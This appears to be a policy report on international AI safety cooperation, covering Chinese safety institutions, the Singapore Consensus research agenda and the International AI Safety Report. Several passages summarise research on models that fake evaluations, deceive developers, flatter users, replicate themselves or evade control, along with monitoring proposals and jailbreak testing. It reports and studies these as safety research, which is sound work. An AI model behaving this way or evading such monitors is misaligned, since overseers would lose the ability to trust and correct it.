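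| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice foreign minister |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on a national AI governance committee; directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute |

Four of the five Chinese participants are at Tsinghua. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Professors are also one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. A Tsinghua professor may therefore have more influence over policy than an American colleague and less freedom to oppose it in public.

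The Shanghai AI Laboratory is even closer to the state. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as at once a developer of advanced models, a government-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of its competitors' models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that his vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, a state security-testing centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

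CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests AI models, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how it invites companies to register for its assessments. BAAI, which helped host the Beijing dialogue, is a government-backed research centre. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it.

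Concordia AI's independence is harder to judge. The Beijing social enterprise says that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and a position as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance is an industry body in name, but CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* traces it to a 2017 initiative led by the state planning agency.

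Concordia AI's staff have strong Western connections too. Its founder is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and used to work at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). His colleague Kwan Yee Ng is a research affiliate at Oxford and has written for the International AI Safety Report, according to her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile. The organisation needs goodwill in both China and the West. This matters because English-speaking readers get much of their information about Chinese AI safety from its newsletter and databases.

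### How China got its own AI safety association

In February 2025 most of this group took a joint name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It brings together universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed centres such as BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research groups under the industry ministry. Its website lists Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou among its leaders. Fu isn't listed there but has been the association's main public advocate.

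Singer and colleagues trace the association to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes with Chinese scientists and officials present. For months nothing suggested that China would follow. Then, at BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a Chinese institute, in response to comments from the American-based scientist Max Tegmark. In July the party leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it meant.

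Rival groups then competed for the role. The city governments of Beijing and Shanghai each set up a safety body that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the eventual one. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose among the groups. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the side event at the Paris summit where the association first appeared. The official Chinese delegation, led by a vice-premier, kept a low profile in Paris, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

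Foreign contact seems to have given Chinese experts a model to copy and created an international network of institutes that did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) emphasizes the network and treats the association as an attempt to join it. The association's early form fits that explanation well. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers by the three researchers who wrote the Carnegie study, reported that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact legal relationship with the government was unclear.

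The association's founding document refers to AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. China could have joined the conversation without that language, since France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The choice looks like the work of people who already cared about the subject. Singer and colleagues similarly think the government mainly wanted to take part in global discussions, while the experts were genuinely worried. According to his Carnegie Endowment biography, Scott Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, so he has some stake in finding that such contact works.

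The warning about existential risk appears in both the English and Chinese versions of the document, so it was not meant only for foreigners. The versions differ in smaller ways. The English calls for "early warning thresholds", which implies a measurable limit, while the Chinese calls only for early warning. The English commitment to fight disinformation also covers the manipulation of public opinion, while the Chinese mentions only false information. The association's name puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

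### Evidence that the concern is their own

Some Chinese scientists wrote about catastrophic risk well before the first IDAIS statement. In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, who both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. They reviewed possible safeguards and drew on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By 2024 Gao was still the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. But he had raised a different problem from the one Chinese leaders appeared to have in mind when they spoke of "controllable" AI in those years. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they seemed to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology.

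Members of the current group also have earlier records on AI safety. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 that included safety and controllability. Xue chaired the advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms included keeping AI under human control at all times. In July 2024 he was the lead drafter of a paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the Venice dialogue used the same idea as the title of its statement, though the timing doesn't prove that the title was borrowed from the paper.

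Yao and Zhang say similar things in China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In a lecture published in March 2026, Zhang said the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. He also put artificial general intelligence 15 to 20 years away, much later than many Western researchers predict.

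The best evidence of the scientists' independence is that their priorities differ from the state's. Yao and his colleagues talk about extinction, while an expert who only repeated official policy would talk mostly about harmful content. One major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. After visiting Shanghai in the summer of 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content, and that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities.

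Even so, the ideas did not originate in China. Gao and Huang relied on Western books and papers, and a sceptic in Beijing could reasonably ask whether the group is too close to Oxford and Berkeley. Singer and colleagues describe the group as a minority within Chinese AI policy, which is still mostly about growth and competitiveness. Foreign organisers who keep inviting these five people will hear a sincere Chinese view, but perhaps not a typical one.

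### Evidence that they stay within state policy

The first reason to doubt that Chinese participants speak independently is their jobs. An adviser to the State Council or the chair of a standards group works with officials all the time and would lose a great deal by embarrassing them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. It adds that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Zhou may care only about dangerous capabilities, but he now leads a group inside the standards system, where he can't easily separate that work from the state's political idea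 of safety.

Parts of the association's founding document also match Chinese diplomacy closely. It puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, calls for respect for local legal systems and urges leading countries to help developing ones build capacity. By July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was speaking of "international public goods relating to AI" too, although it meant goods that China provides to others, whereas the scientists meant safety that benefits everyone.

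Open models are a more revealing case. In an article about the association's launch, Fu challenged Bengio, who has warned that publishing the weights of very powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her argument is respectable and many Western developers make it, but it also suits China, which has many of the leading open-model companies. The article alone doesn't show whether she would have published the opposite view if she had held it.

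Other Chinese academics have come closer to Bengio's position. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, concluded that open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but a jump in capability could change this quickly. They proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks and a top category for models that would be seriously dangerous in the wrong hands. Chinese scholars can evidently disagree about openness.

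Chinese participants may be less free to criticize their government. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast series from The Cognitive Revolution about a visit in July 2026, the host asked a professor with many AI safety publications whether people in China read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of runaway AI development. The professor said no, because it was "too political". China also has no equivalent of the small American non-profits where a few people with one wealthy patron can pursue an unpopular idea for ten years. Its AI safety researchers work in universities and have careers to protect. IDAIS has kept to extreme risks, so its statements don't show whether a Chinese signatory could object to censorship or state surveillance.

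These experts seem free to warn about technical dangers, sometimes before officials do, but much less free to criticise how their government uses AI. A Chinese signature under a claim that models deceive their developers is therefore decent evidence of what the signatory believes. A signature under a claim about the role of the United Nations, open models or state hacking is weaker evidence, because someone who disagreed with Beijing would probably stay silent. The early signatures are the most informative, because Chinese leaders have since adopted some of the same language about loss of control, and a scientist who repeats it today takes less of a risk than Yao did in 2023.

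### Western participants also have employers

Western members of these bodies also have obligations. Some work for companies that sell AI, as do their Chinese colleagues from Zhipu and StepFun. Company experts have so far been poor at inviting outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that external reviews of AI companies' risks were "far from independent".

British and American experts also work close to their governments. The UK AI Security Institute is the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so British officials support a report meant to inform them. American government scientists have had to adjust to political change. The founding director of the US AI safety institute resigned shortly after the 2025 change of president, and the Commerce Department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American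 researchers who want to work with BAAI must consider the Entity List, and members of Congress have proposed restricting joint AI research with China. Because the list's exact limits on technical exchange are unclear, a cautious university lawyer might well advise against working with BAAI.

The observers also have ties to AI companies. Anthropic sponsors the podcast that reported from China, and the podcast's host ranked Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else on safeguards, though he cited two outside sources for that ranking.

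Western experts can still dissent more freely than Chinese ones. A British professor can call British AI policy reckless in a newspaper and expect to keep her job, and an American who leaves a company can look for a university or charity to pay for the same work. The charities rely on a handful of donors, as the funding of IDAIS shows, but those donors can't censor a newspaper or stop a critic from finding another employer. Western pressures mostly affect what people find convenient to say, while in China the state can also decide what researchers may publish. For both sides, a finding that goes against the interests of the speaker's own country or employer is better evidence of independence than a claim to be independent, and Chinese researchers have published some findings of this kind.

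### What Chinese researchers have contributed

Concordia AI runs a public monitoring platform, in Chinese and English, that compares the capability and safety of 47 advanced models. It ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ahead of Chinese ones on safety, which a Beijing organisation that wanted only to flatter Chinese industry probably would not have published. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI found the same order when he tested how easily users could trick models into ignoring their safeguards. Gleave and Concordia AI's founder know each other from IDAIS, but they used different methods.

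The platform uses its measurements to calculate a risk index for each type of risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes an earlier round, reports that the highest index recorded had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk indices of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

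The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025 that sets out a procedure for applying red lines. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Each area has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Developers may deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Past a yellow line they must add safeguards and control deployment, and past a red line they must suspend development, deployment or both.

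The first tests covered Chinese and foreign models, and every recent model fell in the green or yellow zone. The laboratory ran evaluations with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, so researchers elsewhere can understand and compare the method fairly easily. More worryingly, its 2026 tests found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when as little as 1–5% of the data was contaminated, which matters to any company that trains on text from the open internet.

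Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on advanced AI safety in 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, as reported by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's host puts the monthly figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at somewhere between 50 and a few hundred. Several Chinese papers address problems central to the Western field. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examines how models behave differently when they recognise a safety test. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) examines models that outwardly comply while their internal representations remain misaligned with human values.

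When Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as their models, and their slides credited Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR. Researchers everywhere build on earlier work, though this could be called imitation. At least one Chinese project seems to have arrived at its idea independently. Its researchers showed how to confine hazardous knowledge to particular components of a model, so that a developer could switch them off or remove them. AE Studio and Anthropic published a similar approach the same month. The Chinese work appeared only as a presentation in Shanghai, and the podcast's team could find no paper.

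Chinese organizations also seem to follow Western safety work much more closely than Westerners follow Chinese work. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to monitor American safety discussions and report on them every day, while the podcast's team found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. If Chinese work has had little influence on the Western field, that is probably partly because Western researchers don't read it.

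State testing is patchier. CAICT's second safety benchmark, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the risks it covers. But according to Concordia AI, the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks. CAICT also doesn't name the models in its published results, so they are of little use to a hospital choosing between two products.

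Chinese companies have done the least. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 that closely followed the ones developers had made at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek did not join the second round, which the association organised in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, according to AI Frontiers, and the companies still had not published the promised risk frameworks in July 2026. The podcast's host suspects that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job and think it would be presumptuous to publish their own. Company staff told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave them with too little computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but a company needs almost no computing power to write down which test results would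 delay a release.

The Chinese experts who attend international meetings have little power to change this. Paul Triolo, who covered the Shanghai laboratory for the same report, found little public evidence that it has legal authority to examine other developers' models before release. Zhou's researchers can design a good test for deception, but DeepSeek or Alibaba could apparently refuse to let them run it on an unreleased model.

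## A research agenda written at a host government's conference: the Singapore Consensus

IDAIS depends on private organisers, but governments can also bring rival countries' scientists together, usually on a larger scale. In April 2025 Singapore invited more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff to a conference and published the result, *The Singapore Consensus*, with their names attached. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the technical AI safety problems they thought most needed research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published an updated edition after a second conference in May 2026.

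### Why Singapore hosted it

The first conference took place on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, whose declaration the United States and Britain did not sign. Governments seemed unlikely to agree on another declaration soon, but scientists could still agree on which questions were unanswered, and a list of open questions commits no government to anything. Song and colleagues gave a more commercial reason, that trustworthy AI lets people "embrace AI with confidence", leaves "maximal space for innovation" and avoids a backlash. That argument probably appeals to a small country that trades heavily with both the United States and China.

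Singapore was also well placed to invite people who rarely met. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China. The 2025 contributors include staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes and 15 people from Chinese institutions, so the conference let the network's members meet Chinese researchers, which the network did not. Many American companies and universities took part, but neither edition lists an American federal agency.

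Singapore gets influence in return for hosting. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), its digital regulator, supplied two of the five writing coordinators in 2025 and four of the seven members of the secretariat in 2026. The second edition comes with a report on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision, which sets out ten principles for managing their risks. The report cites a Singapore government document alongside American, Chinese or European rules under seven of the ten. IMDA published a new version of its framework for agents on 20 May 2026, the day after the conference closed. Singapore can get its rules discussed as equals of the European Union's AI Act, even though it can't make larger countries adopt them.

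### From draft to published text

In 2025 an eight-member planning committee prepared a consultation draft based mainly on the first International AI Safety Report. The committee also drew on 13 other documents that proposed research priorities or classified risks. Eleven of these came from Western organisations or mainly Western teams, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST. The other two, a survey of AI alignment by Ji Jiaming and colleagues and a review of trustworthy AI co-written by Zhou Bowen, came from mainly Chinese teams. Western organisations and researchers had therefore largely set the agenda's questions before the Singapore conference began.

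The organisers sent the draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The published text is dated 8 May, twelve days after the conference. Participants presumably had time to add a missing topic or fix a definition, but not to reorganise the whole agenda.

The writers had more influence than the commenters. Three of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked at Western institutions, two at IMDA and none in China. Song and colleagues twice recommend research on chains of oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and both times they cite a paper co-authored by Max Tegmark of MIT, who was a writing coordinator and sat on the planning committee. Specialists cite the work they know best, so this isn't improper, but it means the choice of writers affects which research a government official reads about.

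For the 2026 edition, the organisers named three lead writers: Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI in Beijing. The draft went to a 14-member steering committee and to the participants, and the text came out in July. Neither edition explains how the organisers chose participants, who resolved conflicting comments or whether anybody had to approve the final wording. The writers, the committee and the host presumably had the final say.

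### What the researchers want to study

Song and colleagues organised the agenda as "defence in depth", which uses several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead straight to harm. The three layers in 2025 were risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for instance, some people attempt a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with an AI system and others attempt it without one, and the difference in their results shows how much the system helps. Song and colleagues also wanted secure testing facilities where an outside evaluator can't copy the model, which is the company's most valuable property, and the developer can't see the tests, since it could then train the model to pass them. Bengio and colleagues point out that even with good tests, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower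 bound on the worst the model could do.

Development covers the ordinary steps of safety engineering, which are to specify what a system should do, check that this is what people need, build it and verify that it meets the specification. Errors can enter at the first step. A developer who trains a chatbot to say things users approve of may get one that flatters them, because flattery meets the specification. For the building step, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. Compared with models given safeguards after training, the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later.

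Control means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is hardest when the system might try to defeat its overseers. One proposal is to have a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger one's work. Another, from Bengio's own research, is an AI that has no goals and takes no actions. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was too high.

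Both editions exclude research on AI policy. The agenda therefore covers how to measure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but not who should set the threshold or what should happen to a company that ignores it. The IDAIS participants in Venice had proposed answers to both questions. Leaving these questions out helped serving officials and company employees take part, but it also made the agenda easier for their employers to ignore.

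### Areas of mutual interest

Competing companies and countries have reasons to keep their research to themselves. The Singapore Consensus therefore marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing even with rivals. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, since a crash frightens passengers away from both. The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues about where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety. Conor McGurk and Saad Siddiqui, who co-wrote that paper, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the private IDAIS dialogues. Siddiqui also attended the government's 2025 conference, so the dialogues and the conference drew on some of the same people.

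The marked topics include risk thresholds, reports of serious incidents, and ways to verify what a developer has done. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added to the list shared filters for removing child abuse material and weapons instructions from training data, the safety of open-weight models, and common standards for agents. Some topics can be shared only in part. A company that discovers its new model could help criminals anywhere has good reason to warn others, but Song and colleagues point out that a method for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to pass on.

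The 2026 edition makes a weakness in this idea more visible. Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research and sharing much of it serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". They also describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to selling AI agents. If so, a company that learns to make its agents reliable has a commercial advantage and would give up money by publishing the method. Incident reports and data filters mostly avoid this problem, because customers rarely choose a product for them.

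The two editions treat hardware controls differently. In 2025, Song and colleagues described mechanisms in AI chips that could block a computing job if it failed an authentication check. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead emphasised chips that can certify who is running what, and how much of it, without revealing trade secrets, and they marked this as an area of mutual interest. A Chinese laboratory that depends on American chips would much rather own chips that certify its work than chips that a foreigner can block. But Western companies also dislike remote blocking, and the 2026 edition still recommends research on tracking illegally distributed computing power, which Chinese participants are unlikely to have requested.

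### Who took part

The organisers report more than 100 participants each year, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The table below counts each person named in an edition once, including committee members, writers and secretariat, by the location of their first listed institution.

| Group | All contributors, 2025 | All contributors, 2026 | Committee, 2025 | Committee, 2026 | Writing coordinators, 2025 | Writing coordinators, 2026 |
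|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries and Israel | 72 (64%) | 51 (43%) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 25 (22%) | 34 (28%) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 15 (13%) | 22 (18%) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All others | 0 | 3 (3%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No institution listed, or location unclear | 1 (1%) | 10 (8%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 113 | 120 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 7 |

A separate participant list on the conference's own site, SCAI (2025), has 111 entries for the first year, so the totals are close but not exact. Five of the 2026 names appear only as secretariat, a category the 2025 edition didn't have. Classifying people by institution also produces some odd results. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI in Beijing, counts under Singapore because his listed posts in 2025 were there. Nayat Sanchez-Pi counts under France because the list puts the French institute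 Inria first, although she also represented its Chilean branch and a French-Chilean AI centre.

The Western share of names still fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. Even if all ten unplaced people in 2026 belonged in the Western group, its share would have dropped from 64% to 51%. Western members also lost their majority on the committee. Part of the fall came from a few large delegations shrinking. The number of contributors listing MIT as their institution fell from six to none, and the number listing Google DeepMind fell from four to one.

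The conference also brought in a much larger share of new people than IDAIS. About 30% of the 2026 contributors had taken part the year before, whereas two-thirds of the signatories at the Shanghai dialogue had signed an earlier statement. But all eight members of the 2025 committee returned in 2026, and Andrew Yao joined them, so the committee included all four IDAIS conveners.

China's delegation grew from 15 members in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the number of Chinese institutions represented rose from five to twelve. In 2025 eight members worked at Tsinghua and none worked for a technology company. In 2026 only three were at Tsinghua, while Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the security company RealAI each had a contributor and CAICT had two. Several of the institutions represented are in Hangzhou or Shenzhen, cities not represented on the IDAIS lists. DeepSeek and Tencent had no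 contributors.

Outside China, the range of participants widened only slightly. India had an official from its IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group. The Gulf had one employee of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. No institution on the 2026 list is plainly African or Latin American, and none is plainly from nearby Indonesia, Malaysia or Vietnam. Distance and expense can't explain the absence of these neighbors, since inviting people from Jakarta would have cost less than inviting people from Boston.

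### What changed in the text, and who changed it

The most prominent change in 2026 was a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers how institutions prepare for AI failures and recover from them. Song and colleagues had given the subject one paragraph. The new section is partly a reorganisation, because it includes the monitoring of AI across society, which used to come under the control area. Bengio and colleagues attribute the change to the growth of actual harm. They cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also link the new area to a chapter on resilience in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The growth in harm and the existing chapter seem enough to explain the new area, and nothing ties it to the newcomers.

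The companion report on agents is better evidence of Chinese influence. Its ten principles are fairly technical. "Least privilege", for example, means that an agent gets only the permissions it needs for the task at hand, and "interruptibility" means that people can stop it and reverse its actions without the agent being able to interfere. For each principle, the report compares official rules and then describes what companies do. Documents from Chinese regulators or state-linked bodies appear in the discussion of official rules under all ten principles, compared with seven for the European Union and six for the United States. Of the report's 124 references, 18 have Chinese titles, whereas none of the 148 references in the 2025 edition did.

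China's gain in influence probably came mainly through Concordia AI, whose staff read Chinese regulations professionally and which now had two writing coordinators, rather than through the company staff who attended. The companion report describes practices at Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI, none of which had a listed contributor, and mentions nothing from Ant Group, which did. It also cites, under three of the principles, the risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, much as the 2025 edition cited Tegmark. This supports treating authorship as a separate test from attendance.

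A few smaller changes line up with individual contributors:

- Pan Xudong of Fudan University joined in 2026. The new edition cites his 2024 research on AI systems that copy themselves, which already existed when Song and colleagues wrote but is missing from their references.
- Zhang Wenxuan of the Singapore University of Technology and Design also joined in 2026. A 2024 paper she co-authored, on how users can defeat safeguards by switching languages, now supports a recommendation to test safety in many languages.
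- Zeng Yi took part only in 2025. The resilience paragraph that year cited two of his papers and raised the question of how institutions should adapt if people come to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities. The 2026 section on resilience has neither the question nor the papers.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for theoretical work on whether advanced AI would accept being switched off, had a contributor only in 2025. The passage on that theory is gone too.

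These matches suggest a link but don't prove one. Redwood Research, another American non-profit, also had a contributor in 2025 and none in 2026, yet the 2026 agenda still includes its work on supervising untrusted models. Some ideas are established enough to stay in the agenda without a contributor to defend them, but ideas from outside the mainstream are more likely to need one.

The Indian and Gulf contributors had little visible influence. The companion report cites no rules or companies from India or the Gulf. The main report acknowledges people the field neglects, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI, and Bengio and colleagues admit that contributors from "some, but not all, parts of the world" drafted it in English. The recommendation about languages, the most useful item for the researcher in Nairobi with the Swahili chatbot, takes up one line, although Singapore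 has led multilingual tests of its own.

### How much agreement "consensus" implies

Only invited people could object to the draft, and an agenda of this kind gives them few specific claims to reject because it mostly lists topics that somebody should study. A researcher who thinks interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) is a dead end can still accept a paragraph on it, particularly if her own subject gets one too. Agreement is harder when money is limited and topics must be ranked. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges this: "Not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize* the research objectives." That is a fairly large exception for a document about research priorities, and it limits the document's usefulness to a funder who could afford only three of the topics.

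In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues wrote that experts had no consensus on how likely loss of control was. Some considered it implausible in the next several years, while others considered it likely. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition has no such passage. Bengio and colleagues still hold that current systems can't cause a full loss of control, but they also write of "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Evidence about autonomous agents had grown between the two editions, so a firmer tone may be justified. But the conclusion mentions "some points of disagreement" without naming any, so readers can't tell whether the sceptics changed their minds, lost the argument or weren't invited to take part again.

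Fu Ying and Bengio had disagreed in public about whether developers should openly release the most powerful models. Bengio and colleagues describe both sides, noting that open release can enable serious misuse and that closed models can concentrate power and hold back science. The contributors reached agreement by focusing on research that would be useful whichever side is right, such as training methods whose effects users can't easily undo. This is a sensible way for rivals to work together, but it gives little help to a government that must decide about a particular release next month.

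The 2026 edition leaves other disputes out entirely. It sorts its research into seven policy areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open models and loss of control. In each, the danger comes from criminals, careless companies or the AI itself. None is about governments using AI for surveillance, censorship or war, subjects on which Chinese and American participants would have found it much harder to agree. Participants in the London dialogue had likewise avoided the subject of state hacking a month earlier.

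The 2026 edition does, however, include a claim that reflects badly on some contributors' employers. The claim is that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that market incentives alone were not enough to make companies use them. The listed contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance. Being listed doesn't amount to a signature, and the 2025 edition had stated that contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

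## Experts nominated by governments: the International AI Safety Report

Britain let other governments choose some of the experts for the International AI Safety Report, whereas in Singapore the organisers chose who would comment on the research agenda. Thirty countries nominated someone, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, whose institutions had supplied no signatory to the first four IDAIS statements. The nominees may comment on drafts, but they don't write the report and can't block it. How much they widened AI safety expertise therefore depends largely on what the writers did with their comments.

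### A British commission

The project started at the Bletchley summit as the "State of Science" report, according to a UK government press release, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version by 75 experts came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors, and two shorter Key Updates appeared that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Both full editions review what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, but neither recommends policies.

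Britain was meant to host the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the web page for the first edition. A year later the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second edition lists 14 secretariat staff, nine at that institute and five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, so everyone who handles the nominees' comments works for the British government or the Chair's institute.

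### Who decides what

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. The United Nations also has a nominee, and the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, later gained one each. The Chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The Chair also presides over at least two panel meetings during drafting, and the secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

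If panel members still object, the Chair and secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version and may have their differing views noted in a footnote or appendix. The Chair also makes the final decisions on the report's scope, who joins the writing group and every word of the text. In Arnstein's terms, the nominees are on one of the middle rungs, where people advise and somebody else decides. Unlike most advisers, though, they are entitled to have their disagreement printed.

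The rules formally covered only the two stages of the first report, and the secretariat was to review them before any later report. The 2026 edition describes much the same process. Its writers and Chair considered reviewers' feedback and used it "where appropriate". But the panel's role may have shrunk. In his foreword to the interim report, reproduced in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for comments on the full draft. For the 2026 edition, the panel "provided technical feedback only".

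Only countries on the panel can nominate experts, and its membership still follows from the guest list Britain drew up for the 2023 Bletchley summit. Under the rules, the organisers should reconsider the membership after each summit. No new country has joined since the interim report, although far more countries attended the Paris summit than Bletchley. South Africa, Argentina, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam have no seat.

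### Dissent on the record

Only one panel member's dissent has its own section in any full or interim edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) ends with a page headed "Differing views", with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In the first, he objected that the tone was too negative and that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for more on AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on. He also considered the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission and wanted the next version to cover them.

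The contents lists of the two full editions show no section for dissenting views. Dissenters may also use footnotes, so this doesn't prove that everyone agreed, but it makes disagreement hard to find. The UK government's summary of the rules, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), presents the right to dissent as a way to promote transparency and a diversity of perspectives, but the right has done little to promote either since 2024.

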